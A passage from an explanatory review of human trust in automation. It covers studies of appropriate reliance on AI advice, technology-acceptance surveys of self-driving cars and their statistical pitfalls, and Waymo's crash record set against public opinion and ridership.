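The criticism that Hoff and Bashir's review overgeneralises is harder to answer. The review combines experiments on many kinds of automation, and researchers now apply its three layers of trust to chatbots, although findings about a pump may not hold for chatbots.

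### Measuring whether people rely on the right advice

Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on performance. Recent research on AI advice has moved in this direction. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured "appropriate reliance", which requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. In most of the studies, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's and then answered again, so the researchers could see when the advice changed an answer.

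An invented example shows what this adds to a simple count of accepted advice. An AI gives advice on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 80 of them. One user accepts the 80 correct answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones, and so gets every question right. Another accepts 80 answers at random. On average, 64 of those are correct and 16 are wrong, so this user gets 68 questions right, fewer than the AI would alone. Both users accepted 80% of the advice and might report the same trust.

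The studies do not show a dependable way to improve appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis counted seven in which the intervention improved it, five in which the intervention made it worse and six with no clear effect. Almost all the participants were novices, so the results may not apply to doctors or engineers using AI in their own field.

Researchers can study trust and behaviour together without confusing them. *Adjust for Trust* describes an experiment in which people report their trust at the end of one problem. On the next problem, if they first disagree with the AI's answer, the researchers record whether they switch to it. Because trust is measured separately and before the choice, the results could be evidence against the idea that trust matters.

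Studying only performance, and not trust, would also miss some of the harm that distrust does. Patton found a correlation of −0.31 between trust and how much people watched the automation, although this figure comes from only two studies, with 35 and six people. Patton argues that an operator who must depend on a system they distrust may watch it more closely, feel more stress and do worse at other tasks, and these effects would not appear in a record of use.

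## Surveys: Choi and Ji on trust and the intention to use self-driving cars

Unlike a laboratory experiment, a survey can reach people who would refuse to use a machine and ask about products that hardly anyone has tried, such as self-driving cars. Surveys cover the middle of the chain, from perceived performance to trust to intention. Most use a version of a model that originally left out trust.

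### A model built for office software

In the 1980s Fred Davis developed the technology acceptance model to predict whether people would adopt new software. Siatitsas (2018), in *Public acceptance and adoption of autonomous vehicles over time*, reports that Davis first tested it on an email service and a file editor at IBM Canada.

Davis's 1989 version starts from two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how far a person believes that a system would improve their performance, and perceived ease of use is how far they believe that using it would take little effort. As in Ajzen and Fishbein's sequence, both beliefs affect the intention to use the system, and intention leads to use.

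Davis's model doesn't account for the risk that a system will hurt its user. That risk is small with a file editor, but a self-driving car could kill its passenger, who has no practical way to check beforehand how it will behave. Dautzenberg and Voß (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for Trust in Automation*, note that Davis developed the model for information systems and that several later versions for cars still omitted trust. Online shopping had already raised a similar problem, because buyers pay sellers they have never met, so Pavlou added trust and perceived risk to the model in 2003.

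### What Choi and Ji found

Choi and Ji, of Yonsei University in Seoul, made the same additions for self-driving cars in their 2015 paper *Investigating the Importance of Trust on Adopting an Autonomous Vehicle*. They surveyed 552 drivers and used nine other measures to try to explain the drivers' intention to use such a car.

| Measure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | The car would be of practical benefit | A main predictor of intention |
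| Trust | The respondent trusts the car | A main predictor of intention |
| Perceived ease of use | Using the car would take little effort | Not among the main predictors |
| Perceived risk | Using the car could do the respondent harm | Lower among people with more trust |
| System transparency | The user can understand and predict what the car does | Went with higher trust |
| Technical competence | The car performs well | Went with higher trust |
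| Situation management | The user can take back control when they want it | Went with higher trust |
| Locus of control | Whether people think their own actions or outside forces decide what happens to them | Predicted intention |
| Sensation seeking | A taste for intense or risky experiences | No significant effect on intention |

All three beliefs behind trust have counterparts in earlier work. Muir and Moray's dairy operators cared most about technical competence, and transparency corresponds to Lee and See's process information. Situation management resembles Muir's advice to leave the human in charge. It seems natural that locus of control also matters, since a self-driving car takes control away from the driver and some people mind that more than others.

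According to Dautzenberg and Voß, in Choi and Ji's model, trust affects the intention to use a self-driving car directly and also indirectly, by making the car seem more useful and less risky.

### How answers become arrows

Choi and Ji analysed their survey with partial least squares, and most later surveys use this method or a similar one. Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they ask respondents how far they agree with several statements about it. The method combines each person's answers into one score for trust, another for usefulness, and so on, weighting the statements so that the scores predict one another well. It then runs ordinary regressions between the scores.

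Each regression gives path coefficients. A coefficient of 0.3 from trust to intention means that if two people differ by one standard deviation in trust but match on the other predictors, their intentions typically differ by 0.3 standard deviations.

Coefficients multiply along a path. Suppose the coefficient from trust to intention is 0.3, from trust to usefulness 0.5, and from usefulness to intention 0.4. The indirect effect of trust is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and its total effect is 0.5. (These numbers are invented.)

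The researcher chooses the direction of each arrow in the model, and the method estimates only its strength. Choi and Ji drew an arrow from trust to perceived risk, assuming that trusting the car leads people to see less danger in it. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues reversed the arrow, and their model fitted their data too. Trust and perceived risk may each affect the other, and a survey taken only once cannot separate the two effects.

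### What the drivers could not know

In Choi and Ji's model, "technical competence" is the respondent's opinion of how well the car performs. All 552 drivers were thinking about the same kind of car, so its real performance did not vary and could not have explained any difference between them, even in a larger sample. In this model, a good car that people underrate would look the same as a bad car that people rate correctly.

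Few people in 2015 had any experience of self-driving cars. In *Driver's Trust and Requirements Study for Autonomous Vehicle Policy*, a companion survey that Choi and Ji co-wrote, Choe, Kim and colleagues (2015) found that their 446 respondents trusted self-driving cars more if they believed that the cars would do the job well (coefficient 0.385) and would run without errors (0.423). How predictable respondents thought the cars would be made no significant difference to overall trust, and Choe and colleagues suspect that people with no experience of the cars could not judge predictability.

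The respondents also trusted the self-driving functions more than the car's other functions. Choe and colleagues attribute this to vague hopes about a technology that people had not tried, and warn against reading it as real confidence. Their group interviews with 17 drivers support this caution, since most of the drivers said they could not trust the safety of a self-driving car. They worried about hacking, malfunctions and whether the car would understand traffic situations.

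Opinions about an unfamiliar product can also change quickly. Siatitsas compared surveys of the Seattle area from 2015 and 2017 and found that interest in self-driving cars had grown noticeably. The personal characteristics that predicted acceptance had changed too, so a model fitted to one year's survey may not fit a later one.

### When two questions are really one

People who like the idea of self-driving cars will probably agree that the cars are useful and trustworthy, that their friends would approve, and that they themselves intend to use one. The answers would then correlate strongly even if none of these beliefs caused any other.

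In the largest recent survey, *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, Saravanos (2026) analysed the answers of 18,603 drivers in 17 countries who had read a description of a car that drives itself under certain conditions but may ask the driver to take over. Saravanos used a later model based on Davis's that adds social influence (whether people who matter to the respondent would approve), expected enjoyment, and whether the respondent would have the resources and help to use the car.

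The model explained 82.7% of the variation in intention. Usefulness had the largest direct coefficient, at 0.382, followed by social influence at 0.331, enjoyment at 0.185 and ease of use at 0.054. Age, gender and experience with driver assistance all had coefficients of 0.03 or less in size. Social influence had a larger total effect, 0.825, because in this model approval from others also makes the car seem more useful, more enjoyable and easier to use.

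The model did not include trust. Trust may still matter, because usefulness and the other measures may capture some of its effect. A high percentage of explained variation is therefore poor evidence that a model includes the right variables.

Part of the 82.7% comes from overlap between the questions. Researchers check for this by dividing the typical correlation between statements about two different concepts by the typical correlation between statements about the same concept. A ratio close to 1 means that respondents hardly distinguish the two concepts, and a common limit is 0.90. The ratio was 0.966 for usefulness and intention, and 0.950 for social influence and intention. Saravanos concludes that the survey only partly separates the concepts. The model also predicted individual answers no better than a plain regression did, so its links between beliefs did not improve its predictions.

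Overlap can also distort the coefficients. With two predictors, trust and usefulness, the coefficient of trust is

$\beta_T = \dfrac{r_{TI} - r_{UI}\, r_{TU}}{1 - r_{TU}^2}$

where $r_{TI}$ is the correlation of trust with intention, $r_{UI}$ that of usefulness with intention, and $r_{TU}$ that of trust with usefulness. Say trust correlates 0.7 with intention and usefulness 0.8. If trust and usefulness correlate 0.7 with each other, trust gets a coefficient of 0.27. If they correlate 0.9, it gets −0.11. People who trust the car more are just as keen to use it in both cases, but in the second case an unwary reader would conclude that trust puts people off.

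Predictors probably overlapped in *Shaping the Future of Urban Mobility* (2024), a survey in Shanghai. Perceived risk lowered intention, with a coefficient of −0.46, which fits Choi and Ji's reasons for including it. But usefulness had a standardised coefficient of 1.677, and values above 1 usually mean that predictors overlap heavily. Ease of use also had a direct coefficient of 0.599 on perceived risk, as if easier cars seemed riskier. The path through usefulness more than cancels this (0.92 × −1.064 = −0.98), so overall the model links ease of use with lower perceived risk. Large coefficients with opposite signs are another common symptom of overlap.

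### Does the finding hold up?

Later studies mostly agree that trust goes with intention but disagree about the route. Dautzenberg and Voß compare several of them:

| Study | Direct effect of trust on intention? | Indirect effect of trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2012), commercial drivers' views of monitoring systems | Yes | Not found |
| Choi and Ji (2015), self-driving cars | Yes | Through usefulness and perceived risk |
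| Hegner and colleagues (2019), fully automated vehicles | Yes | Through usefulness |
| Motamedi and colleagues (2020), full driving automation | Not found | Through perceived safety |

Some of these differences may be real, since a monitoring system in a lorry differs from a driverless car. Others may arise because a direct effect can disappear when a study also measures something similar to trust. *Psychological factors affecting potential users' intention to use autonomous vehicles*, a more recent survey, again found direct effects of both trust and usefulness.

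Saravanos also summarises meta-analyses of this research, in which the recurring predictors of acceptance include trust, usefulness, perceived risk, safety, enjoyment, social influence and ease of use. Their strength varies with region, level of automation, age and whether people would own or share the car. So Choi and Ji's main result has held up as a correlation, but developers can't apply a single coefficient for trust everywhere.

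Some surveys rank trust above usefulness. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which initial trust mattered most for attitudes to cars that sometimes hand control back to the driver. A similar model fitted to drivers in Hong Kong explained 68% of the variation in intention to use self-driving cars. The 2026 paper also criticises such surveys for defining usefulness by future benefits, such as shorter journeys, without asking whether respondents think local human drivers have become dangerous. Someone who would choose a self-driving car mainly because it crashes less may therefore have no good way to say so in the survey.

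#### Trust in the car or trust in the company

Lee and See argued that people who trust a machine may partly be trusting its makers. *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support* tests how much each kind of trust matters by asking separately about the competence and the integrity of the technology and of its manufacturer. Together, these four measures explained 29% of the variation in people's intention to adopt self-driving vehicles, beyond what the researchers' other measures explained.

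Three of the four measures predicted intention, but the manufacturer's integrity did not. In a parallel study about aircraft, the four measures added only 9%, and only the two competence measures had clear effects. If that pattern is general, a company will persuade more people to use its product by convincing them it knows how to build it than by advertising its good character. *Trust in driverless cars* (2018) similarly found that reliability and meeting people's expectations of performance were important for adoption. Its respondents also had significant worries about location tracking and hackers, which a record of safe driving would not address.

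### Crashes and crime

"Safety" can mean different things to a passenger, and survey results depend on how the researcher asks about it. *The roles of perceived personal safety and perceived vehicle safety*, by Yin, Cherchi and colleagues, cites earlier findings that look contradictory. In one survey, 82% of participants ranked safety as their most important concern about self-driving cars, and in another, 84% rated it the most important benefit. Both results could be right, because people may expect the cars to be safer eventually and still be afraid to ride in one now.

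Yin and colleagues separated vehicle safety, the fear that the taxi will malfunction or hit someone, from personal safety, the fear of robbery or assault in a taxi with no driver. They surveyed 509 people in Newcastle and 544 in Toronto, and had each person make eight choices between an automated taxi and an ordinary one. The taxis differed in fare, waiting time, journey time, number of customers and customer rating, and some of the automated ones were electric. These choices are hypothetical, but unlike questions about intentions alone, they require people to weigh their trust against money and time.

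Perceived vehicle safety and perceived personal safety were both associated with higher trust, and higher trust was associated with choosing the automated taxi. Vehicle safety had the stronger association with trust in both cities, with a coefficient of 0.783 in Newcastle and 0.889 in Toronto, compared with 0.296 and 0.401 for personal safety.

Dividing the coefficients by the fare coefficient converts them into money. In Newcastle, one extra point of trust on a five-point scale increased the automated taxi's appeal as much as a fare cut of about £4.90. An extra point of perceived vehicle safety was worth about £3.85 through its effect on trust, and an extra point of personal safety about £1.45. A good customer rating was worth about £1. An operator in Newcastle could therefore make up for some distrust with lower fares, but this would be expensive.

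Yin and colleagues also tested models with the paths arranged differently. When perceived safety could affect choices both directly and through trust, the direct effects were no longer significant. When trust came before perceived safety, personal safety no longer mattered. Models in which safety and trust each affected choices separately fitted the data less well. This is some of the better survey evidence that perceived performance affects trust, which in turn affects intention, because the researchers tested alternatives. But all the models were fitted to answers that people gave in one sitting.

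Two of the three statements that Yin and colleagues used to measure trust are about the companies that make and run the taxis and the authorities that regulate them. Only one, about reliability on populated streets, concerns how the taxi drives.

### The same model applied to chatbots

*Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (2022) also extended the technology acceptance model to voice assistants and other smart technologies that people already use. In its first study, the trust statements were about whether the assistant served the user's interests, whether personal data was safe and whether the authorities kept companies under control. None was about whether the assistant's answers were correct, so a score for "trust in AI" may have little to do with performance.

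Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, used a similar model to study people who turn to chatbots such as ChatGPT for emotional support. They surveyed people in seven countries in November 2025 and analysed responses from the 1,343 who had used a chatbot this way. People who saw more benefits used chatbots more often (a coefficient of 0.476), and so did people with more trust (0.348). Trust depended most on whether people felt their conversations were private (0.486) and much less on how human the chatbot seemed (0.153).

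The link from trust to use was strong among people with a degree, but not significant among people without one or people aged 45 and over. In the latter two groups, use depended almost entirely on perceived benefits. Amat-Lefort and colleagues conclude that these users bypass trust, and worry that people with the fewest other sources of help are relying on chatbots without having considered whether the chatbots deserve their trust.

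This may be right, but the survey can't show that such people adopt chatbots without trust, because the analysis left out the 3,298 respondents who had never used a chatbot for emotional support. If many people without a degree never tried one because they distrusted it, trust would have determined who became a user but explained little of the difference in use among those who did. The result does suggest that once people are using a product, their trust in it may be a weak predictor of how often they use it.

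### From intention to use

The technology acceptance model promises that intention leads to use, but most surveys of self-driving cars stop at intention, because respondents had no such car to use. The missing step weakens the connection between trust and use. If trust affects use only through intention, then

$r_{\text{trust, use}} = r_{\text{trust, intention}} \times r_{\text{intention, use}}$

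If trust correlates with intention at 0.6 and intention correlates with use at 0.5, trust would correlate with use at 0.3 and account for 9% of the variation in use. Patton's average correlation between trust and reliance is lower, at 0.15, although it comes from machines that people already had in front of them.

Asking people for their reasons does not solve the problem. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* cites a survey in which 41% of people said they would not consider a self-driving car because they did not trust the technology. That is good evidence of how people explain their reluctance, but it does not show whether they would still refuse a cheap driverless taxi waiting outside on a wet night.

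People don't always act on their intentions, as Jieun Lee's engineering students showed. The students could try a pump, so their answers should have been better informed than those of drivers imagining a car.

The technology company Baidu runs driverless taxis at scale in Wuhan, China, which let researchers study people with real experience of them. Cai and Wang (2025), in *From Trial to Deployment*, surveyed 336 people, 60% of whom had ridden in one. About 66% agreed that the taxis were safe, 80% were willing to try them and 59% planned to use them regularly. They also asked respondents to rank a driverless taxi against an ordinary taxi, public transport and a private car for ten real journeys in the city, using actual fares and times. About half ranked the driverless taxi first for at least five journeys.

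Cai and Wang's data are consistent with intention having a strong effect on how often people chose the driverless taxi, or no effect, although they describe it as one of the two strongest influences. The coefficient for intention was 0.29, but its t-value, which compares an estimate with its uncertainty, was 0.42. A result normally needs a t-value of about 2 to count as significant. The other influence, which they call cost sensitivity, had a t-value of 0.44. The coefficient for trust was negative, which is probably another sign of overlapping measures.

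The outcome was still a stated preference, since nobody checked how many trips the respondents actually took. About half of the original responses came from people approached near the taxis' pick-up points, who were presumably more interested in them than the average resident.

Baidu heavily subsidised the service, charging roughly a third of ordinary taxi fares. In the Wuhan survey, only 36% of respondents said they would keep riding frequently if fares matched or slightly exceeded those of taxis, and 34% said they would not. Higher fares would not make the cars less safe or, presumably, less trusted, but many people who intended to ride regularly might stop.

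## Deployed driverless taxis: safety records, opinion and ridership

Driverless taxis are the clearest public test of whether people leave a safe system unused, because crash records, opinion polls and ride counts all exist for the same service. The Wuhan survey recorded only what people said about their travel, whereas companies in California report their driverless rides to a state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The polls and ride counts still come from different people, so it is easier to tell from them that opinion and use don't match than to tell why.

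Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020. American companies must report their driverless crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders can work out a company's crash rate only if it publishes its mileage, as Waymo does.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car by the end of June 2026. They drove 92.1 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles and the rest in Austin and Atlanta.

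Comparing Waymo fairly with human drivers takes some work because minor collisions are reported differently. For years Waymo had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, whereas people often don't report minor damage such as a dented bumper. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of those Waymo reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour.

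Waymo concentrates on crashes that are hard to overlook, such as those that injure someone or set off an airbag. To calculate a human crash rate for comparison, it divides the number of passenger-vehicle crashes in police records from the same areas by the miles people drove there, leaving out freeways. It gives extra weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. About 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so it raises the human injury rate to account for them.

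On this basis, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The table shows the main types of injury crash over the same distance, regardless of fault.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
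|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles colliding side to side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes improved least, presumably because a Waymo car can avoid hitting the car in front but can do little about the driver behind.

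The gap is widest for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Human drivers would have had about 58 of these over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about three. A count this small is uncertain, but even nine crashes, roughly the top of the 95% confidence range, would be about 84% fewer than the human figure.

Deaths alone are still too rare for a comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human driving would lead to about three deaths in 271 million miles. Over that distance, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have one death or none about one time in five. Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because its mileage is too small for a significant result.

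### What outside researchers accept and question

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, checked Waymo's record by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of each driverless-car incident that companies reported from mid-2021 to 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Removing duplicates, crashes on private land and cars that a human was driving left 736 incidents. They thought 22% of these were worth a police report, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no driver.

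Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers" but says the federal data are too poor to monitor a large expansion.

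Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had few crashes to count. Waymo itself reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin and 90% fewer in San Francisco. The small number of crashes may explain the gap between the two methods in Austin, but is less likely to explain the one in San Francisco. The methods cover different years and different kinds of crash. Teoh and colleagues also compared Waymo's cars, which mostly drove in the city, with drivers across an urban area that includes Oakland. If the city's denser streets have more crashes, this comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting could also explain the 35% figure for San Francisco.

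The IIHS study is not fully independent of Waymo. It had to use the company's own mileage figures, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written guidelines for such comparisons with Waymo researchers. Deciding what a reasonable person would report also takes judgment. But studies using insurance claims and other data have reached similar conclusions, which makes it less likely that one bad assumption produced the result.

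In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo car. Empty cars lower the injury rate without any better driving, because they have no one inside to injure. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less frequent. A rough calculation supports the reply. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that about 52% of Waymo's miles in California carried a passenger in the third quarter of 2026. Dividing all of Waymo's injury crashes by that share of its miles gives about 1.29 per million miles, still about two thirds below the human rate.

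Critics also ask whether the average human driver is the right standard. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a lower crash rate does not by itself make a fleet "safe". Streetsblog USA's report on their study calls the human bar "way too low". By contrast, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. Both can be right. Driverless taxis replace roughly average drivers, so the average is a sensible standard for deciding whether to allow them, but a poor one for deciding when their makers can stop improving them.

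The safety record also covers a limited range of driving conditions. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow. The record also reflects the work of both the cars and Waymo's remote staff. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California in one quarter at which these staff helped a car, about four for every hundred rides.

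Crash rates don't capture everything that worries people about driverless taxis. Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, lists reports of Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses, into a crime scene and into floodwater. Cars that do these things may still injure fewer people than human drivers do, but people who hear about such incidents have a reason to doubt the cars' driving decisions.

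### What people believe

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 U.S. adults, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, 16% said somewhat comfortable, and 7% said very or extremely comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

The American motoring association AAA found that the share of people who would trust a self-driving car rose from 9% in 2024 to 13% in 2025. About six in ten were afraid to ride in one, and 53% of drivers said they would not choose a robotaxi. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) covers drivers with at least some familiarity with vehicle automation. Their comfort with robotaxis declined over those years, while driverless taxis went from a trial to a public service. Their comfort with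 fully automated trains and subways increased.

The mismatch between driverless taxis' safety record and public opinion is clearest in Los Angeles. University of Southern California (USC) researchers surveyed 1,280 county residents between February and May 2026, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Only 9% considered driverless taxis safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any way of travelling in the survey. In 67 million miles in Los Angeles, Waymo's cars had 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and none that caused a serious injury or death. The researchers say it is unclear whether residents distrust the cars or the way other drivers will behave around them.

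The same residents rated the taxis better on crime. About 23% thought driverless taxis were safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. Yin and colleagues distinguished this personal safety from vehicle safety. Having no driver makes people feel safer from other people but less safe from crashes, so someone could choose a driverless taxi for personal safety while believing that it is more likely to crash.

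Trust also depends on the purpose of the trip. JD Power, a market research company, found in 2026 that 54% of consumers had high trust in self-driving vehicles for picking up food but only 31% for transporting children.

Waymo began testing in Toronto in October 2026, and the polling firm Liaison Strategies surveyed 1,000 residents by telephone the following month. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports that 64% supported tests with a human driver aboard, but only 36% supported paid rides without one and 51% opposed them. About 45% thought driverless cars would make the streets more dangerous for pedestrians and cyclists, and 19% thought they would make them safer. In other cities, Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. In July, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (Axios, 2026) called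 the IIHS study "a key milestone for earning public trust", but four months later few people in Toronto seem to have taken in such findings.

Some people oppose driverless cars for reasons other than safety. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that British people fear job losses most. A better crash record cannot ease that fear and might increase it, since a safer car is more likely to replace a driver.

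### How a distrusted service fills its cars

Waymo carried more passengers in California than ever before while most people were telling pollsters they would rather not ride. Hubbard's figures, from the CPUC, show 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than in September 2025.

The two facts are compatible because a taxi service needs few customers. Assuming the average user took three rides that month, the rides came from about 510,000 people, less than 2% of California's adults. Nationally, the 23% of adults who told Pew they would be at least somewhat comfortable number about 60 million. Waymo could grow for years without changing the mind of anyone who is afraid of it, so ridership is a poor measure of public opinion.

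Low use is an equally poor measure of distrust. Only 5% of the Los Angeles respondents had taken a driverless taxi in the past year, but just 28% had taken an Uber or Lyft. If everyone who took a driverless taxi also used Uber or Lyft, nearly one in five ride-hailing customers had tried a driverless ride, although Waymo served only part of the county. Pew's national figure is also 5%, and Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* puts it at roughly one adult in fourteen. Many Americans have no service near them, which alone could explain why so few have ridden.

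The Toronto poll avoids most of these complications because it asked people to choose between two cars that would arrive at the same time. When both rides cost $20, 71% chose the car with a driver and 15% chose Waymo. When Waymo was $5 cheaper, 27% chose it and nearly 60% still chose the driver. Since availability and waiting time were equal, this is the best evidence here that attitudes keep customers away from the service. The choice was hypothetical, so the poll has the same weaknesses as all surveys of intention, but it also shows that a 25% discount can win over many people without any change in the car's safety.

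In 2026, ridership followed changes in the service more visibly than changes in opinion. It averaged about 288,000 rides a week in July and August, down from 315,000 in June, then rose to about 357,000 in September. The dip coincided with a pause in Waymo's freeway trips, which the company resumed only gradually from the end of July. Hubbard also found that the company's total mileage rose 18% in the third quarter while its rides fell 3%, and suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand. If so, Waymo may eventually have to attract people who are less keen than its current riders, and non-riders' low opinion of the service would then start to affect its business.

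#### A worse impression and more would-be riders

According to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*, Americans' impression of the Waymo brand declined during 2026, while the share who would consider using it grew faster.

Waymo's impression score may have fallen while consideration rose simply because more people formed an opinion of the company. YouGov measures impression by whether someone feels positively or negatively about a brand, and scores of this kind usually subtract the negative answers from the positive ones. Consideration counts only people who might become customers. Suppose that, of 100 people, 20 like Waymo, 15 dislike it and 65 have no opinion, and that 8 would consider riding. A year later, after Waymo has expanded to more cities and received more news coverage, 26 like it, 27 dislike it and 13 would consider riding. The impression score has fallen from +5 to −1 while consideration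 has risen by more than half, and nobody needs to have changed from liking the company to disliking it.

The invented numbers show only that the pattern is possible. Some people may also have come to think worse of Waymo but still planned to ride because it was cheaper or arrived sooner. To tell these explanations apart, a survey would have to ask the same people both questions over time. Either way, a company that tracks only its number of potential customers could miss a growing group of people who want its cars off their streets.

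### Does riding build trust?

In the Pew survey, 40% of people who had taken a driverless ride said they would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. The survey doesn't show whether riding made people more comfortable or whether people who were already comfortable were more likely to ride.

But the riders chose to ride, so they may have been more comfortable to begin with. Out of every 100 adults in the survey, about five had taken a ride, and two of those were comfortable. About five more were comfortable but had never ridden. If riding changed nobody's mind, about two in seven of the people who were already comfortable chose to ride, compared with about three in 93 of the rest. That large difference is plausible, because few people pay for a ride that frightens them. The survey is therefore compatible with riding having a large effect on trust,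 or none.

The opinions of people who live near the cars are somewhat better evidence, because residents did not choose for their city to have them. In 2024, JD Power found that confidence was 20% among people nationally with no experience of the technology, but 34% among people in robotaxi cities who had not ridden. *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* (Kothari) likewise reports that people in Waymo's cities are more likely to accept driverless cars. But companies choose their cities, and may choose places where people already like new technology. Polls of the same city before and after the cars arrived would be much stronger evidence.

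The best evidence that riding itself raises trust comes from Jieun Lee's driving simulator, where everyone rode, willing or not, and many more drivers said they trusted the car at the end than at the start. They knew the simulator could not hurt them, so the gain may not be as large on real streets. Still, a first ride probably raises trust, and people who never take one don't enter the loop between trust and use that Lee and See described.

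Riders can't tell from their own trips whether that trust is warranted, because even injury crashes are too rare for most riders to see one. Someone who takes two average-length Waymo rides a week for ten years will travel about 4,400 miles. The chance of an injury crash during those rides is about 1 in 340 at Waymo's rate and 1 in 60 at the human rate. A smooth ride rightly reassures Waymo's riders, but it would reassure them almost as much in a rival's car with a far worse record.

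### Crashes in the news

One publicised crash can reach far more people than many uneventful rides. Teoh and colleagues cite two crashes that they say were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle threw the person into its path.

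AAA's polls allow a rough check. The question is whether drivers would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

| AAA poll | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018, after the Uber crash | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| Early 2023 | 68% |
| Early 2024, after the Cruise crash | 66% |
| 2025 | About 60% |

The Uber crash fits the idea that crashes make people more afraid of driverless vehicles. The first two figures, from Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018), show fear rising by ten points within months. The Cruise crash fits less well. The largest rise, 13 points according to Automotive Fleet, came before that crash and surprised AAA's director of automotive research. After the crash, the figure in Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* was slightly lower than the year before. A national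 poll might miss a fall in trust in San Francisco, and fear might have dropped further without the crash. But opinion clearly also changes for reasons other than the latest accident, and by 2025 fear was lower than it had been before the Uber crash.

### People who never ride can still decide

Someone who distrusts a driverless taxi can refuse to ride, and can also ask a government to keep it off the road. Cruise is the clearest case of a service losing permission. Three weeks after the San Francisco crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits to run cars without a driver, and Cruise soon took its driverless cars off public roads nationwide. General Motors later stopped funding the service.

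The regulators acted because of a crash and how Cruise had dealt with them, so this was not a case of the public blocking a safe system. In 2024 NHTSA announced an agreement with the company over its failure to report the crash fully. Whether Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers is unknown, because the company never released enough mileage for researchers to work out a comparable rate. The suspension also stopped people who were happy to ride, so the fall in rides to zero doesn't measure how much riders trusted the cars.

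Waymo has so far had more success with the state. According to Hubbard, the CPUC allowed it in August 2026 to serve Sacramento, San Diego and more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles, so its permitted territory now covers 18 counties. Ontario's government let it test in Toronto, where it plans to carry passengers from 2028. That step could be contested, judging by the Toronto poll, in which 35% wanted more testing with a driver and no public driverless rides, 30% wanted a trial of driverless rides in selected areas, 18% wanted to end testing and 11% wanted a permanent paid service.

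Voters may also want conditions instead of a ban. Ardary (2026) reports in *Poll* that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

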